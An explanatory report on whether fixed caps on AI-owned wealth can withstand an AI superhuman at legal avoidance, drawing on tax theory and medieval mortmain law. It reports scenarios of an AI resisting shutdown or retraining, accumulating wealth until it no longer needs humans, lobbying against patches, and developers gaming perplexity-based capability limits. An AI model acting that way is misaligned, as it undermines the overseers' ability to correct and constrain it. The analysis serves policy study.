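# Whether Fixed Caps on AI Wealth Can Withstand an AI That Is Superhuman at Legal Structuring

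## Proposed caps on AI-owned wealth and the legal terms needed to discuss them

A cap on AI wealth is a legal limit on how much an AI system may own in its own name. The idea comes from recent legal writing on whether AI systems should be able to hold property and make contracts, as companies do. Writers who favour such rights usually also want to limit them, because an owner can turn wealth into power.

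A limit set as a fixed number is easy to state and check, but everyone can see exactly where it lies. Taxpayers with good lawyers have long arranged their affairs to end up just on the right side of such limits. An AI that did this work better than any human adviser might keep within a cap on paper while the wealth under its control went on growing. A legislature could instead forbid "excessive" or "abusive" accumulation and let judges decide what counts. That rule would be harder to work around, but it would also leave an AI owner that wanted to obey less sure of what it may do. Most of the evidence on this trade-off comes from tax, where planners and authorities have contested limits for centuries.

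### The case for letting an AI own property

Today AI systems are property, and the companies that build them decide what happens to them. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, argue that this will become dangerous. They focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work and can carry out long plans. They expect such systems' goals to differ somewhat from their owners' goals. For example, an owner whose system shares 40 percent of the owner's goals would prefer one that shares 80 percent, and so will switch off or retrain the current system. Because the system can plan, it will foresee this and have reason to resist.

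Lopez's *AI Legal Personhood* sets out the payoffs in Salib and Goldstein's model. If humans and AI leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does (5,000 against 3,000, or 1,000 against nothing), so both attack and end up with a third of what they would have had if neither attacked.

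Salib and Goldstein think small contracts that courts can enforce could help keep the peace between humans and AIs. A contract not to destroy one another would not help, since nobody would be left to sue after a breach. In a small contract, humans might supply computing power in exchange for a cure for a cancer. Each trade leaves both sides a little richer, and war would end all future trades, whose combined value over time exceeds anything an attack could win. Peace and war are then both stable outcomes, but both sides gain far more from peace. The AI also needs property rights, because it gains nothing from a payment it cannot keep.

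All this assumes that humans will still have something to sell. A reader of the LessWrong forum's post on *AI Rights for Human Safety* asked whether capable AGIs with property rights would soon own everything. Goldstein replied by pointing to comparative advantage, which the article explains with a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 of billable time, so she pays a slower accountant $300. An AI far better than people at every task might hire them for the same reason. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that this depends on which resource the AI runs short of. If it runs short of computer chips, trade can continue, because people do not need such chips to live. If it runs short of energy, people are competing with it for that energy, and it does better to take the energy than to trade.

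### Duties, taxes and one cap without a figure

The same rights that let an AI trade also let it grow rich. It could spend the money on data and computing power to make itself more capable, or on weapons and political influence. Salib and Goldstein describe a scenario in which an AI that humans could still have defeated accepts these rights, trades peacefully for years, and uses the proceeds to become so strong that it no longer fears a conflict or needs the trade. They still think rights lower the danger on balance, because in their model an AI of middling power without rights attacks almost at once. That conclusion depends heavily on the model. If an AI without rights might not attack, granting rights does less to reduce the risk of conflict, and the danger from the AI's added strength matters more in comparison.

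Salib and Goldstein's remedy is to attach duties to the rights. An AI might have to refrain from improving its own capabilities without human oversight, and perhaps from improving at particular tasks that humans still do better. It would also be barred from investing in weapons or political influence. To make these duties enforceable, the AI would disclose information to regulators as a public company does, log how much computing power it spent on which tasks, cooperate with monitoring and hand over copies of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Penalties would depend on how much a breach helped the AI become too powerful to govern, since a breach will often cause no immediate harm. Salib and Goldstein would also withhold some rights altogether, including privacy and reproduction. Withholding the right to reproduce is important for any cap because an AI can copy itself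 as easily as a person copies a file, and if each copy counted as a separate owner, a hundred copies could hold a hundred times the limit.

None of these duties limits how much an AI may own. The ban on buying weapons, for example, applies equally to an AI with $1,000 and one with $1 billion. The companion essay, Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, responds to the worry about inequality by proposing to tax and redistribute large fortunes "whether held by humans or AIs", but gives neither a rate nor a threshold. It also argues that growth will more than make up for the resources humans lose to AIs. On this argument, even if AIs consumed half of all resources, humans would be better off once the economy was more than twice the size it would otherwise have been. This concerns the total resources left for humans, and doesn't address how much power a single very rich AI would have.

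Reuven Avi-Yonah, a tax scholar at the University of Michigan, relies on tax from the start. In *Taxation of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he, Salama and colleagues propose making an autonomous AI a legal person separate from the company that owns it. They call an AI autonomous if neither its programmers nor its owner can dictate, replicate or predict what it does, and they count ChatGPT as an example. The owner would either put the system in a shell company with no other assets or bear full liability for its actions. The AI would pay tax on its own income in the countries where its users are. The rate would rise with a score for the harm it causes, such as the percentage of its answers that are fabricated. The owner would calculate the score and the tax authority would audit it. Ideally the tax would raise no money, because the harm would have stopped.

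In an interview with Michigan Law, Avi-Yonah gave a simpler version: open a bank account for the AI, tell it to maximise the balance by all lawful means, and let the tax rate push it towards good behaviour. He said he wants a new tax rather than a change to the corporate one because large technology companies have avoided corporate tax very effectively by shifting profits overseas and lobbying. That should worry him about his own scheme too. The AI could raise its balance by doing less harm, but its instruction equally allows it to look for a lawful way to improve its score without changing its conduct, or to have its income arise somewhere else.

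Lopez's proposal is the only one of the four that mentions a cap on wealth. Lopez, of the AI Rights Institute, would create a legal status called "Digital Entity" for systems that pass months of behavioural testing, register and take out liability insurance. Such an entity would own its earnings and be liable for its own debts. It could not take part in politics, and it would pay a wealth tax that becomes confiscatory "at extreme levels". New entities would face caps on the size of their transactions and could own only what directly supports their work, such as servers and offices. An entity created by another would start under its creator's restrictions, which partly addresses the copying problem. The proposal also includes "wealth caps tied to active operations". Lopez gives no figure for any of this, and if a cap varies with the size of a business, someone would have to judge how much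 wealth the business requires. The proposal is also slightly at odds with the AI Rights Institute's *What We Believe and What We Don't Believe*, which says that AI should have the same restrictions that bind humans, because humans face no general cap on wealth.

So the leading proposals consist mostly of duties and taxes, and where a cap does appear it has no number.

### What the law allows now

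American states are moving the other way. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* counts four that have banned legal personhood for AI: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) described Tennessee's bill as still pending in late June, but AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor had already signed it, so the count of four is probably right. At least nine state legislatures have passed or considered similar bans, and Oklahoma's House approved its version by 94 votes to 2. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, as introduced, would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from obtaining legal personhood.

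Missouri's Senate Bill 859 would stop an AI from holding title to any property, including intellectual property and digital assets (Didonna, 2026, *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers*). One could call that a cap of zero. The bill would also bar AI from serving as an officer, director or manager of a company, which would close one obvious way around the ban, where an AI runs a company that owns things on its behalf.

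The legal position elsewhere is less certain. In 2017 the European Parliament voted 396 to 123 for recommendations that included exploring a status of "electronic persons" for advanced robots, but the idea then stalled, according to Lopez. Salib and Goldstein, Avi-Yonah and Lopez all write about ownership by AIs as a future reform, so it is likely, though not proven, that no country allows it.

### An example cap and the terms that go with it

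Nobody has proposed a number, so this report uses an invented rule that no AI holder may have net assets above $10 million on 31 December. An AI holder is an AI system that owns property in its own name under a proposed legal regime, and its net assets are what it owns minus what it owes. The form of this example cap matters, but the amount is arbitrary.

The example cap is a bright-line rule, a legal limit that depends on a fixed, checkable fact such as a number or a date. The alternative is a standard, a legal test that uses words like "reasonable" or "abusive" and has to be judged case by case. For example, a seaside town could adopt a rule that bans dogs from the beach between 1 May and 30 September, or a standard that requires owners to keep their dogs under proper control. The rule would exclude a well-behaved dog on 1 May and allow a badly behaved one on 30 April. The standard would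 treat both dogs more sensibly, but owners cannot be sure in advance what a warden will think. Few rules are completely clear-cut. The example cap depends on somebody valuing the assets, and shares in a private company or the rights to a piece of software may have no market price.

Suppose an AI holder has $12 million in mid-December. On 30 December it gives $3 million to a new foundation, whose charter commits it to paying the AI's computing bills, and reports the gift in full. That leaves the AI with $9 million on 31 December. This is legal structuring, which means arranging transactions, contracts and entities so that the law treats them in a chosen way. It is also avoidance, which means reducing a legal burden through arrangements that are disclosed or lawful in form, though they may fail if challenged. Moving the $3 million to an account the AI never reported would instead be evasion,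 which means escaping a legal burden by concealment or false statement. An investigator who finds the hidden account wins the case, but the gift to the foundation was reported, so the only dispute is how the law should treat facts that everyone accepts.

Legislatures have two main tools for that argument. A general anti-avoidance rule, or GAAR, is a statute that cancels the benefit of an arrangement that meets the words of the law but defeats its purpose. Under a GAAR, the authority could treat the foundation's $3 million as still belonging to the AI, which would put the AI $2 million over the cap. A purpose test denies a benefit when obtaining it was a main purpose of the arrangement. Here the authority would ask why the AI set up the foundation, and the date of the gift would count against the AI. An AI that had supported an independent foundation for years would have a better answer. Both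 tools are standards, despite the word "rule" in GAAR, and a legislature can combine either with a numerical cap.

### What "superhuman at legal structuring" means

The phrase "superhuman at legal structuring" is vague without a measure. The natural comparison is with the best human advisers working on the same problem, such as the example cap. An AI could outperform them in four ways.

A superhuman AI could search more arrangements than human lawyers. Suppose, for illustration, that one arrangement in a thousand would get past the cap and that each attempt is independent. A team of lawyers that examines 20 arrangements has about a 2 percent chance of finding one that works. A system that examines 5,000 has a better than 99 percent chance, even if it is no cleverer than the lawyers about any single one. If no arrangement works, both will fail however many they examine. The count also has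 to exclude arrangements that would collapse as soon as an authority challenged them, or a system could score well by producing many useless arrangements.

An AI that is superhuman at legal structuring could spend less on each structure. A holder with $100,000 at stake will not pay $200,000 in fees for a bespoke arrangement, but it will pay $50. At that price, planning that was once worthwhile only for the very rich becomes worthwhile for every holder near the cap.

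Speed is a separate advantage, best measured as the time between a rule's publication and the first arrangement that defeats it. Legislatures usually respond to a known gap with a patch, a new rule written to close it. If a planner needs a day to get around each patch and the legislature needs a year to pass one, the cap can be avoided nearly all the time.

The last measure is originality, the number of the AI's successful arrangements that no experienced adviser had thought of. This is the hardest to test, because the examiners would have to recognise as valid something they had never seen. It may also matter most to whoever drafts the cap. Drafters can ask tax lawyers for every trick they know and block them all in the rule, but that doesn't protect against a trick that none of the lawyers knows.

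## Theory: why fixed limits attract planning and what vaguer standards change

Lawyers and economists who compare rules with standards usually start from Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), which treats the choice as a question of when someone works out what the law requires. A legislature that writes a rule does that work in advance, and everyone afterwards looks up the answer. If it writes a standard instead, it leaves most of the work to the people who must obey the law, their advisers and eventually a judge. A rule therefore takes more work to write than a standard but less to apply.

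Whether a rule or a standard is cheaper overall depends on how often people use the law. Suppose a rule costs $5 million to draft and $1,000 each time someone applies it, while a standard costs $500,000 to draft and $20,000 each time. The rule is cheaper after about 237 cases. Kaplow's reasoning therefore favours a rule for ordinary holders, because the example cap would apply to every AI holder every year. It favours a standard for unusual arrangements, because any one scheme for getting round the cap may come up only a few times before somebody challenges it, and a legislature that settled the treatment of thousands of such schemes in advance would waste most of its effort.

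Kaplow argues that the crudeness people often complain about in rules comes from simplicity, and that drafters can make a rule as detailed as they like. A long enough rule could in principle treat every arrangement as a wise judge would, but drafters can only write for the cases they have thought of.

### Rare transactions become common

David Weisbach, a law professor at the University of Chicago, explained in his 1999 article *Formalism in the Tax Law* why fixed rules are such a problem in tax. Drafters write rules with common transactions in mind and accept that they will get some rare ones wrong. Those errors would do little harm if the transactions stayed rare, but once taxpayers see that one is taxed too lightly, they can choose to enter into it, and it can become common.

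Suppose the drafters of the example cap decide to ignore prepaid computing, because few holders pay more than a month ahead and valuing the unused part is a nuisance. Among 1,000 AI holders, perhaps ten have prepaid $50,000 each, so the cap leaves out $500,000 in total. Once planners notice the gap, 300 holders near the limit prepay $2 million each, and the same rule leaves out $600 million.

A legislature that relies on rules alone has to write another rule for prepayments, and then one for whatever replaces them. Weisbach concluded that a simple rule backed by an anti-abuse standard may work better than an ever longer list of rules. Gergen (2001), in *The Common Knowledge of Tax Abuse*, illustrates the combination with American partnership tax. When a partnership pays out assets to a partner, correcting the recorded cost of what remains requires an expensive valuation of the partnership's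 property, but skipping the correction can let the partners claim the same loss twice. The Treasury lets them skip it, even knowingly, if they reached that position in the ordinary course of business, but not if they set up an otherwise pointless partnership to manufacture the loss.

### How far avoidance could go

The economist Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1985 that in perfect capital markets, where anyone can borrow and trade without limit or cost, a well-advised taxpayer could avoid nearly all tax on capital income, and perhaps tax on wages too.

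One way to do it is to make two opposite bets. An investor buys $1 million of a company's shares and also sells $1 million of the same shares short, a bet that pays off if the price falls. If the price rises 10 percent, the shares gain $100,000 and the short position loses $100,000, so the investor is no richer or poorer. In December the investor closes the short position, reports the $100,000 loss and opens a new short position to match the shares. The gain on the shares isn't taxed until they are sold. If the law lets investors set such losses against wages, the investor can wipe out the tax on a $100,000 salary without taking any risk.

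Congress has since restricted this particular trade. Even without the restrictions, most people could not have used it freely, because lenders set limits, brokers charge fees and good advice is expensive. These frictions are much of the reason that taxes on capital raise any money. A superhuman AI would remove the cost of advice and much of the cost of running complicated positions, but it would not lead lenders to raise their limits.

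The condition behind Stiglitz's result applies to the example cap. If the law treats two economically equivalent positions differently, and moving between them is cheap, holders will move to whichever the law favours. The result itself doesn't transfer directly, because the two opposite bets leave the investor's net assets unchanged and so would not help an AI holder that was over the limit.

### Four ways to meet the example cap in form only

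Arguments about the cap will be over the terms "net assets", "31 December" and "AI holder", since nobody can dispute the figure of $10 million.

The most obvious way around a fixed cap is a low valuation. Suppose an AI with a $10 million cap has $8 million in cash and a translation program it wrote itself. One appraiser expects steady sales and values the program at $6 million. Another expects a strong competitor next year and values it at $1 million. The AI is $4 million over the cap by the first appraisal and $1 million under it by the second, and neither appraiser has lied. American savers have similarly used low valuations to fit valuable shares into Roth retirement accounts, which limit yearly contributions.

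Timing matters because the cap is measured on a single day. American tax law has the same weakness with marriage, because a couple's status on the last day of the year determines how they file. Gergen describes couples who divorced in December and remarried in January because they would pay less tax as single people. The courts refused to treat them as single. Gergen adds that a couple should count as single for that year if they could persuade a court that they had divorced after a foolish holiday quarrel and made up in the new year. The two couples would have done the same things on the same dates for different reasons.

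An AI's measured wealth also depends on how its payments are classified. An AI that sends $3 million to a data centre on 20 December has spent the money if the payment is a fee, but still owns a $3 million asset if the payment is a deposit it can reclaim. Lawyers can draft a contract that falls between the two, such as one for computing credits that never expire and that the data centre will usually buy back.

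The last weakness of a fixed cap is in defining who counts as the owner. An AI might place assets with a foundation, a company, a friendly human or a copy of itself, and a list of forbidden owners can leave some out. Gergen describes how Congress created a vehicle for turning loans into securities and barred most entities that pay no tax from holding one particular interest in it. Congress left Native American tribes off the list, so the industry placed those interests with tribes. Gergen thinks Congress would clearly have included tribes if anyone had thought of them.

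A planner can also combine these openings. With ten variations on each of the four there are 10,000 combinations.

### A model of gaps and patches

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, calls such moves hacks. In *A Hacker's Mind* (2023), he extends the term from computers to any system of rules, including tax law. He defines a hack as something the system permits although its designers neither intended nor foresaw it. The comparison with software suggests that the outcome depends on whether planners find gaps faster than legislatures patch them, and on whether the gaps ever run out.

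Suppose planners find r gaps a year and the legislature takes T years to patch each one. On average, about r × T gaps are then open at once, just as a café with 30 new customers an hour, each staying half an hour, has about 15 people inside.

Suppose human planners find one gap every two years (r = 0.5) and the legislature takes four years to close each one. On average, two gaps are open at any time. If a superhuman planner found 50 gaps a year, the average would rise to 200. To keep it at two, the legislature would have to close each gap in about 15 days.

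The comparison makes the human case look safer than it is. If planners find gaps at random intervals and an average of two are open, at least one is open about 86 percent of the time, so a holder that can use any gap can already escape on most days. Raising the average to 200 mainly increases how many holders can escape. A gap that depends on owning farmland is no use to a holder whose wealth is all in software, but with 200 open, most holders could probably find one that fits.

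So far the supply of gaps in the model has been endless. Suppose instead that the cap starts with G gaps and each patch opens k new ones on average. Patching the first G opens G × k more, patching those opens G × k², and so on. If k is below 1, the total number ever found is G/(1 − k). With 100 initial gaps, the total is 200 when k is 0.5 and 1,000 when k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the total has no limit.

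Whether leakage has to continue for ever therefore depends on k. The planner's speed doesn't change that, and when k is below 1, a faster planner even makes the leakage end sooner. Suppose there are 100 gaps at the start, k is 0.5 and there is a four-year delay before each patch. Patches would eventually open another 100 gaps, making 200 in total. Human planners finding one gap every two years would need 400 years to find them all. A planner able to find 50 a year would need about 30 years, and the legislature would have closed three quarters of the gaps within ten. But the cap would leak very badly in the meantime, and an AI that grew rich during those years could spend some of the money on lobbying against the remaining patches, which would lengthen the delay, T.

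How the legislature writes its patches affects k. Gergen mentions an American rule against disguised sales, in which an owner passes property to a buyer through a partnership to avoid tax on the gain. The Treasury presumes there was no sale if the two transfers are more than two years apart, so a determined taxpayer waits two years. The patch gives planners a new line to aim at, though waiting is a nuisance and some people will not bother. A patch that removes a distinction should do better. If the example cap applied to average net assets over the year, a gift on 30 December would achieve very little. But appraisers would have to value the assets much more often, and would have more to disagree about.

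G also depends partly on the planner, because it counts only the gaps the planner can find. A cap might have 20 gaps that human advisers could find and 2,000 that a superhuman AI could find. A law that has worked well for decades could therefore still have many undiscovered gaps.

### What a standard changes, and the formalist objection

A standard lets a judge strike down an arrangement that no drafter foresaw, without waiting for a patch. In the model, this removes a share of the gaps as soon as planners find them. Against a superhuman planner, that share would have to be very large. If 200 gaps would otherwise be open, officials and courts must defeat 99% of them to leave two. Some of this reduction would come from deterrence, since a holder that expects to lose in court and pay a penalty may not try such an arrangement.

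The planner can also adapt to the standard. American courts have tested transactions for motive and for economic substance, meaning a change in the taxpayer's real position apart from tax effects. Nobody can observe a motive directly, and critics of the motive test have long said that taxpayers can easily fake one. An AI that plans years ahead could document a sensible business reason for everything it does. Economic substance is harder to fake because the AI has to take a real risk or give something up, but it could look for the smallest risk that a court would accept. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to use contracts and courts for their own ends, and warns that legal doctrine could become "malleable" in their hands. That would weaken standards at least as much as rules, because much of a standard's content comes from arguments made in court.

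Formalists hold that judges should apply tax rules as written, and that unclear law does more harm than the gaps it is meant to close. Joseph Isenbergh, a Chicago law professor, argued this in a 1982 article. Gergen quotes his description of anti-avoidance decisions as "an essentially aesthetic response" to taxpayers whom judges thought unworthy of success. A judge who dissented in a later shelter case accused his colleagues of applying a "smell test" and said the tax authority should take its complaints to Congress or write new regulations.

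The formalists are right that the two tests do not explain the results. For example, to save tax, a donor might give a charity shares that have risen in value instead of selling them and giving the cash, which the charity would have preferred. The gift looks suspect on motive and substance, yet Gergen says no tax lawyer would call it abusive. Other cases are less clear, such as an owner converting a limited liability company into a corporation just before a merger, purely to make the merger tax-free. Gergen expects most lawyers to think this would survive a challenge, although cautious ones would advise running the business as a corporation for some time first. Nobody knows how long the owner should wait, or whether waiting is necessary at all.

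Isenbergh also argued that tax lawyers gain from this, because they sell their feel for what courts like and dislike. Gergen replied that mastery of the rules would probably be worth even more if artful plans always succeeded. His reply is stronger when the planner is superhuman. If courts applied the example cap exactly as written, the advantage would go to the AI holder best at finding gaps, which is probably the one the legislature most wanted to restrain.

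Judges could try to avoid both problems by deciding such cases on stated legal principles, as the tax scholar Alan Gunn proposed. For the example cap, the principle might be that no AI should control more than $10 million by any route. Gergen objects that principles applied without regard to motive would let judges override simplifications the legislature chose deliberately. For example, if the rule ignored prepayments, a judge could still count them and put a holder that had prepaid for computing in the normal way over the cap.

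Gergen's defence of standards is weaker for AI holders. He argues that vague tests work tolerably well because good tax lawyers know when they are pushing the law hard, even where they can't state a rule. That sense comes from decades of cases and from a profession that broadly believes in the integrity of tax law. There are no cases about AI-owned wealth, and an AI holder may not share the profession's beliefs. In the early years of a cap, holders that wanted to comply would have little to guide them.

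### Choosing what to measure

A legislature could also make planning harder by limiting something easier to measure than net assets. A limit on gross assets would take no account of debts, so nobody could argue about which debts are genuine. A limit on a physical quantity, such as one megawatt of electricity per AI holder, would need no appraisers. There would be fewer ways around such limits, although someone would still have to decide whose electricity it was, and holders could time their use around an annual meter reading just as they could time their holdings around a cap that applies on 31 December.

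The drawback is that the quantity may stop tracking what the legislature cares about. If chips become twice as efficient, an AI can do twice as much with the same megawatt.

AI companies faced a similar choice in late 2026, when they discussed how to limit AI's capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued for perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training, and a lower score means better predictions. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as unsure about what comes next as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman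 also called for agreed limits, with safeguards required before each step up, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commenter from the AI evaluation group METR who prefers perplexity to a limit on computing power because much recent progress has come from using computing power more efficiently. A limit on computing power alone would miss that progress, just as the one-megawatt limit would miss better chips.

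Critics soon found ways to game perplexity too. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a one-in-four chance. If the word is a single token, the perplexity is 4. If the word is two tokens and the model gives each a one-in-two chance, the perplexity per token is 2, although the model predicts the word no better. Lower perplexity suggests a more capable model, so the limit would be a minimum. A developer close to that minimum could switch to longer tokens, which would raise the perplexity per token without changing what the model can do. Measuring perplexity per character would prevent this.

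A limit on perplexity leaves a larger gap, which is harder to close. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that pretraining loss, another way of expressing perplexity, doesn't depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. Models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems in that stage. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, reports that three successive Claude models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (about 0.876 against 0.902), which should have made it more capable, but it scored 137 against o3's 149. Kaplan also warned that developers could change the measured loss by changing how they set up the training or format the test. A limit might even push them towards more reinforcement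 learning, which could be more dangerous.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress a perplexity limit would miss. Among models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52 percent as fast as the capability of the best models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they do, especially once a cap is in force. The data come from a period when nobody had a reason to hold perplexity down. Under a cap, developers would put more effort into whatever the cap ignored, much as Weisbach's taxpayers move into lightly taxed transactions, so the figure could well be higher.

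Pachocki and Kaplan both favour using several measures together. The equivalent for AI wealth would be to limit net assets, gross assets and electricity at once, so that an arrangement would have to avoid all three limits. For example, running up a debt to a friendly company might lower an AI's net assets but would leave its gross assets unchanged. However, each extra measure brings its own definitions, which a planner can try to exploit.

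### The values of k, r and T

The model depends on three numbers that theory cannot supply. T is the easiest to find, because legislatures leave dated records of when a scheme came to light and when they acted. Estimating r for a superhuman planner would require testing AI systems on real statutes, and the estimate would be lower if drafters had used similar systems to search for gaps before the law took effect.

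The value of k is the hardest to estimate, because the legislature needs to know whether it is above or below 1. After 20 patches, a k of 0.9 would have produced about 18 new gaps and a k of 1.1 about 22, and chance alone could easily move either count by four. At the human pace of one gap every two years, collecting even that much evidence would take about 40 years, and the legislature would still not know whether its patching would ever end.

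## History: medieval English limits on land held by the Church

English kings and parliaments spent about three centuries trying to limit the land of monasteries and other religious houses. This is the oldest well-documented contest over a limit on an owner that, like an AI holder, never dies. The statutes are dated, so they also give real examples of T, the delay before a patch in the gaps-and-patches model.

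In medieval England, a landholder held land from a lord, who was either the king or held it from another lord. The holder owed the lord services, such as fighting. When the holder died, the heir paid the lord to take over the land. If the heir was a child, the lord kept the income from the land until the child came of age, a right called wardship, and could sell the right to arrange the child's marriage. If the holder died without heirs, the lord got the land back.

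Suppose a manor brings in £20 a year. Over a century, four heirs each pay the lord £5 to inherit it, and one of them is eleven years old, so the lord also takes ten years' income. The lord receives £220, about a ninth of everything the manor produced. If the family instead gives the manor to an abbey at the start of the century, the lord receives none of this, because an abbey never dies, marries or leaves a child as heir. Lawyers called this kind of ownership mortmain, French for "dead hand". Sandra Raban's *The Statute of 1279 and Its Antecedents* (1982) describes how landlords were already complaining about it in the late twelfth century.

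### The ban of 1279 and the sham lawsuit

An earlier law had required religious houses to get the lord's consent before they took land. They took land without it, according to the preamble of Edward I's statute of November 1279, which Fordham's *Statute of Mortmain* prints in full. The new statute banned any transfer of land into mortmain, on pain of forfeiture. This let houses keep the land they had but set a cap of zero on new land.

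The immediate lord had a year to seize land transferred in breach of the ban. If he did nothing, the next lord up had six months, and so on up to the king. The people who lost money from a breach therefore had a reason to look for one, and some did. Raban's *Enforcement of the Statute* mentions William Tochet, who took back land at Appleby from Thornholme Priory because his tenants had used a lease as cover for a permanent transfer.

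The statute also contained something close to a general anti-avoidance rule. It covered land taken "under colour of gift or lease" and by any other "craft" or "wile". Raban writes in *Manipulation of the Statute* that the drafters had foreseen some of the likely devices and hoped these words would catch them, but that in practice it was hard to separate an abuse from a permissible arrangement. She considers tactics of "nominal legality" a far greater danger to the statute than outright evasion, which officials could pursue and punish. A legislature that backed the example cap with a broad standard would be repeating a combination that did not settle the matter more than 700 years ago, though Edward's judges had no earlier decisions to guide them on what counted as a "wile".

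An old Encyclopaedia Britannica article, *Mortmain*, describes one early way around the ban, a sham lawsuit. A knight who wanted to give a farm to an abbey would have the abbey sue him for it, pretending that it had always owned the farm. He offered no defence, the court ruled for the abbey, and on paper nobody had given anything away. In 1285, six years after the ban, Parliament told the courts to have a jury examine the abbey's claim even when nobody contested it. A 1290 statute, reproduced in the Ames Foundation's *Statutes De Donis and Quia Emptores*, let free men sell their land but repeated that none of it might come into mortmain by "scheming or contriving".

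### How the use worked

The longest-lasting device was the "use", in which one person owned land for the benefit of another. The word comes through French from the Latin *opus*, which meant "benefit" to lawyers.

Suppose a knight called Hugh wants an abbey to have the income from his farm. He transfers the farm to four friends, who become its full legal owners and promise to pass the rents to the abbey. A royal officer checking the farm's ownership will find four laymen. The abbey owns no new land, but it collects the same money as if Hugh had given it the farm. When one of the friends dies, the other three still own the farm, and they add new owners before the group dies out. Nobody ever inherits the farm, so the lord also loses the payments due at a death.

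Parliament closed this route in 1391. Anyone who held land for the use of a religious house had until Michaelmas to get a royal licence for it or sell it, and would otherwise forfeit it. The Act, reproduced in the Ames Foundation's *The Age of Equity*, applied the same rule to guilds and fraternities. It came 112 years after the original ban, and the route was probably open for most of that time, since Raban says few of the devices were new even in 1279.

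Even then, some religious houses kept acquiring land through intermediaries without a licence. Nichols (2009), in *The Augustinian Canons in the Diocese of Worcester*, describes a 1456 transfer of land to five men on condition that they pass it to Lanthony Priory. The first of the five shared a name with the prior's brother. The priory never obtained a licence for the gift, although three years before the transfer it had paid £20 for a general licence that might well have covered it. Nichols guesses that the canons found the paperwork too much trouble.

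### Lay landowners, the Statute of Uses and the trust

Lay families found the use just as helpful. A landowner could transfer his estate to friends, who held it for his benefit while he lived and for his son's afterwards. He then died owning no land, so his lord could not claim a payment from the heir or the land's income while the heir was a child. The landowner could also choose who would have the land after him, which the ordinary law of inheritance mostly did not allow.

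A statute of 1267 let lords challenge such transfers if they were made in collusion to defeat a wardship, which was in effect a test of the transfer's purpose. In a case of 1371 from the Ames Foundation's collection, a knight claimed the manor and young heir of a dead tenant. His opponents produced a deed that gave them the manor outright. The knight answered that they had agreed to hand it to the boy when he grew up. The court let him argue this although the deed mentioned no such promise. His opponents denied the agreement, and the court had to summon the witnesses to the deed. A family could make the lord's task harder by not writing the promise down.

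An unwritten promise was risky for the family too. In about 1420 Thomas Messynden complained that his father had transferred land worth £10 a year to four men, two of them parsons, who were to give it to Thomas when he turned 18. He was now 18 and they refused. The ordinary courts could not help him, because they considered only who held legal title. So he petitioned the chancellor, the king's chief minister of justice, whose court, the Chancery, decided these cases by conscience. By the middle of the century the Chancery regularly enforced such promises. The risk that friends would be dishonest had helped discourage avoidance, and a royal court reduced that risk while the king was losing revenue to the same kind of arrangement.

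In 1490 Parliament gave lords the wardship of a young heir whose father had been the beneficiary of a use, but landowners could avoid this by leaving a will that dealt with the land. Henry VIII wanted the revenue back, and in 1535 he obtained a ruling, in a case about Lord Dacre's estates, that put such wills in doubt. Many families' arrangements depended on them, which made Parliament readier to accept the king's terms, and it passed the Statute of Uses in 1536.

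Under this statute, if four friends held a farm for Hugh's benefit, the law treated Hugh as the legal owner, and his lord could collect at his death as before. The statute removed the distinction that planners had been exploiting instead of adding a new one. It was very unpopular. Rebels in the north demanded its repeal, and in 1540 Parliament gave landowners a limited right to leave land by will.

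The statute did not apply to leases, or to cases where the friends had real work to do, such as collecting rents and paying them out. Lawyers also tried to avoid it by stacking one use on another. Suppose Hugh transfers the farm to Robert for the benefit of William, who is to hold it for the benefit of Hugh's daughter Joan. The statute moved legal ownership from Robert to William but no further. In 1557 judges decided that Joan got nothing, because the second use contradicted the first. During the seventeenth century, however, the Chancery began to make people in William's position honour the arrangement, which restored the old device under the name of the trust. The statute itself had created this gap, since nobody had needed a second use until Parliament neutralised the first. In 1738 the chancellor, Lord Hardwicke, complained that the great statute had done no more than add three words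 to a conveyance.

Hardwicke was a little unfair to the Statute of Uses. The Crown collected substantial sums from wardships for about a century after 1536, and in 1660 Parliament abolished most of the feudal dues that uses had been designed to avoid. By the time trusts became common, the government had much less reason to stop them. The statute had achieved much of its purpose, although trusts outlasted it and are now an ordinary way to hold family wealth.

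### Licences to exceed the limit

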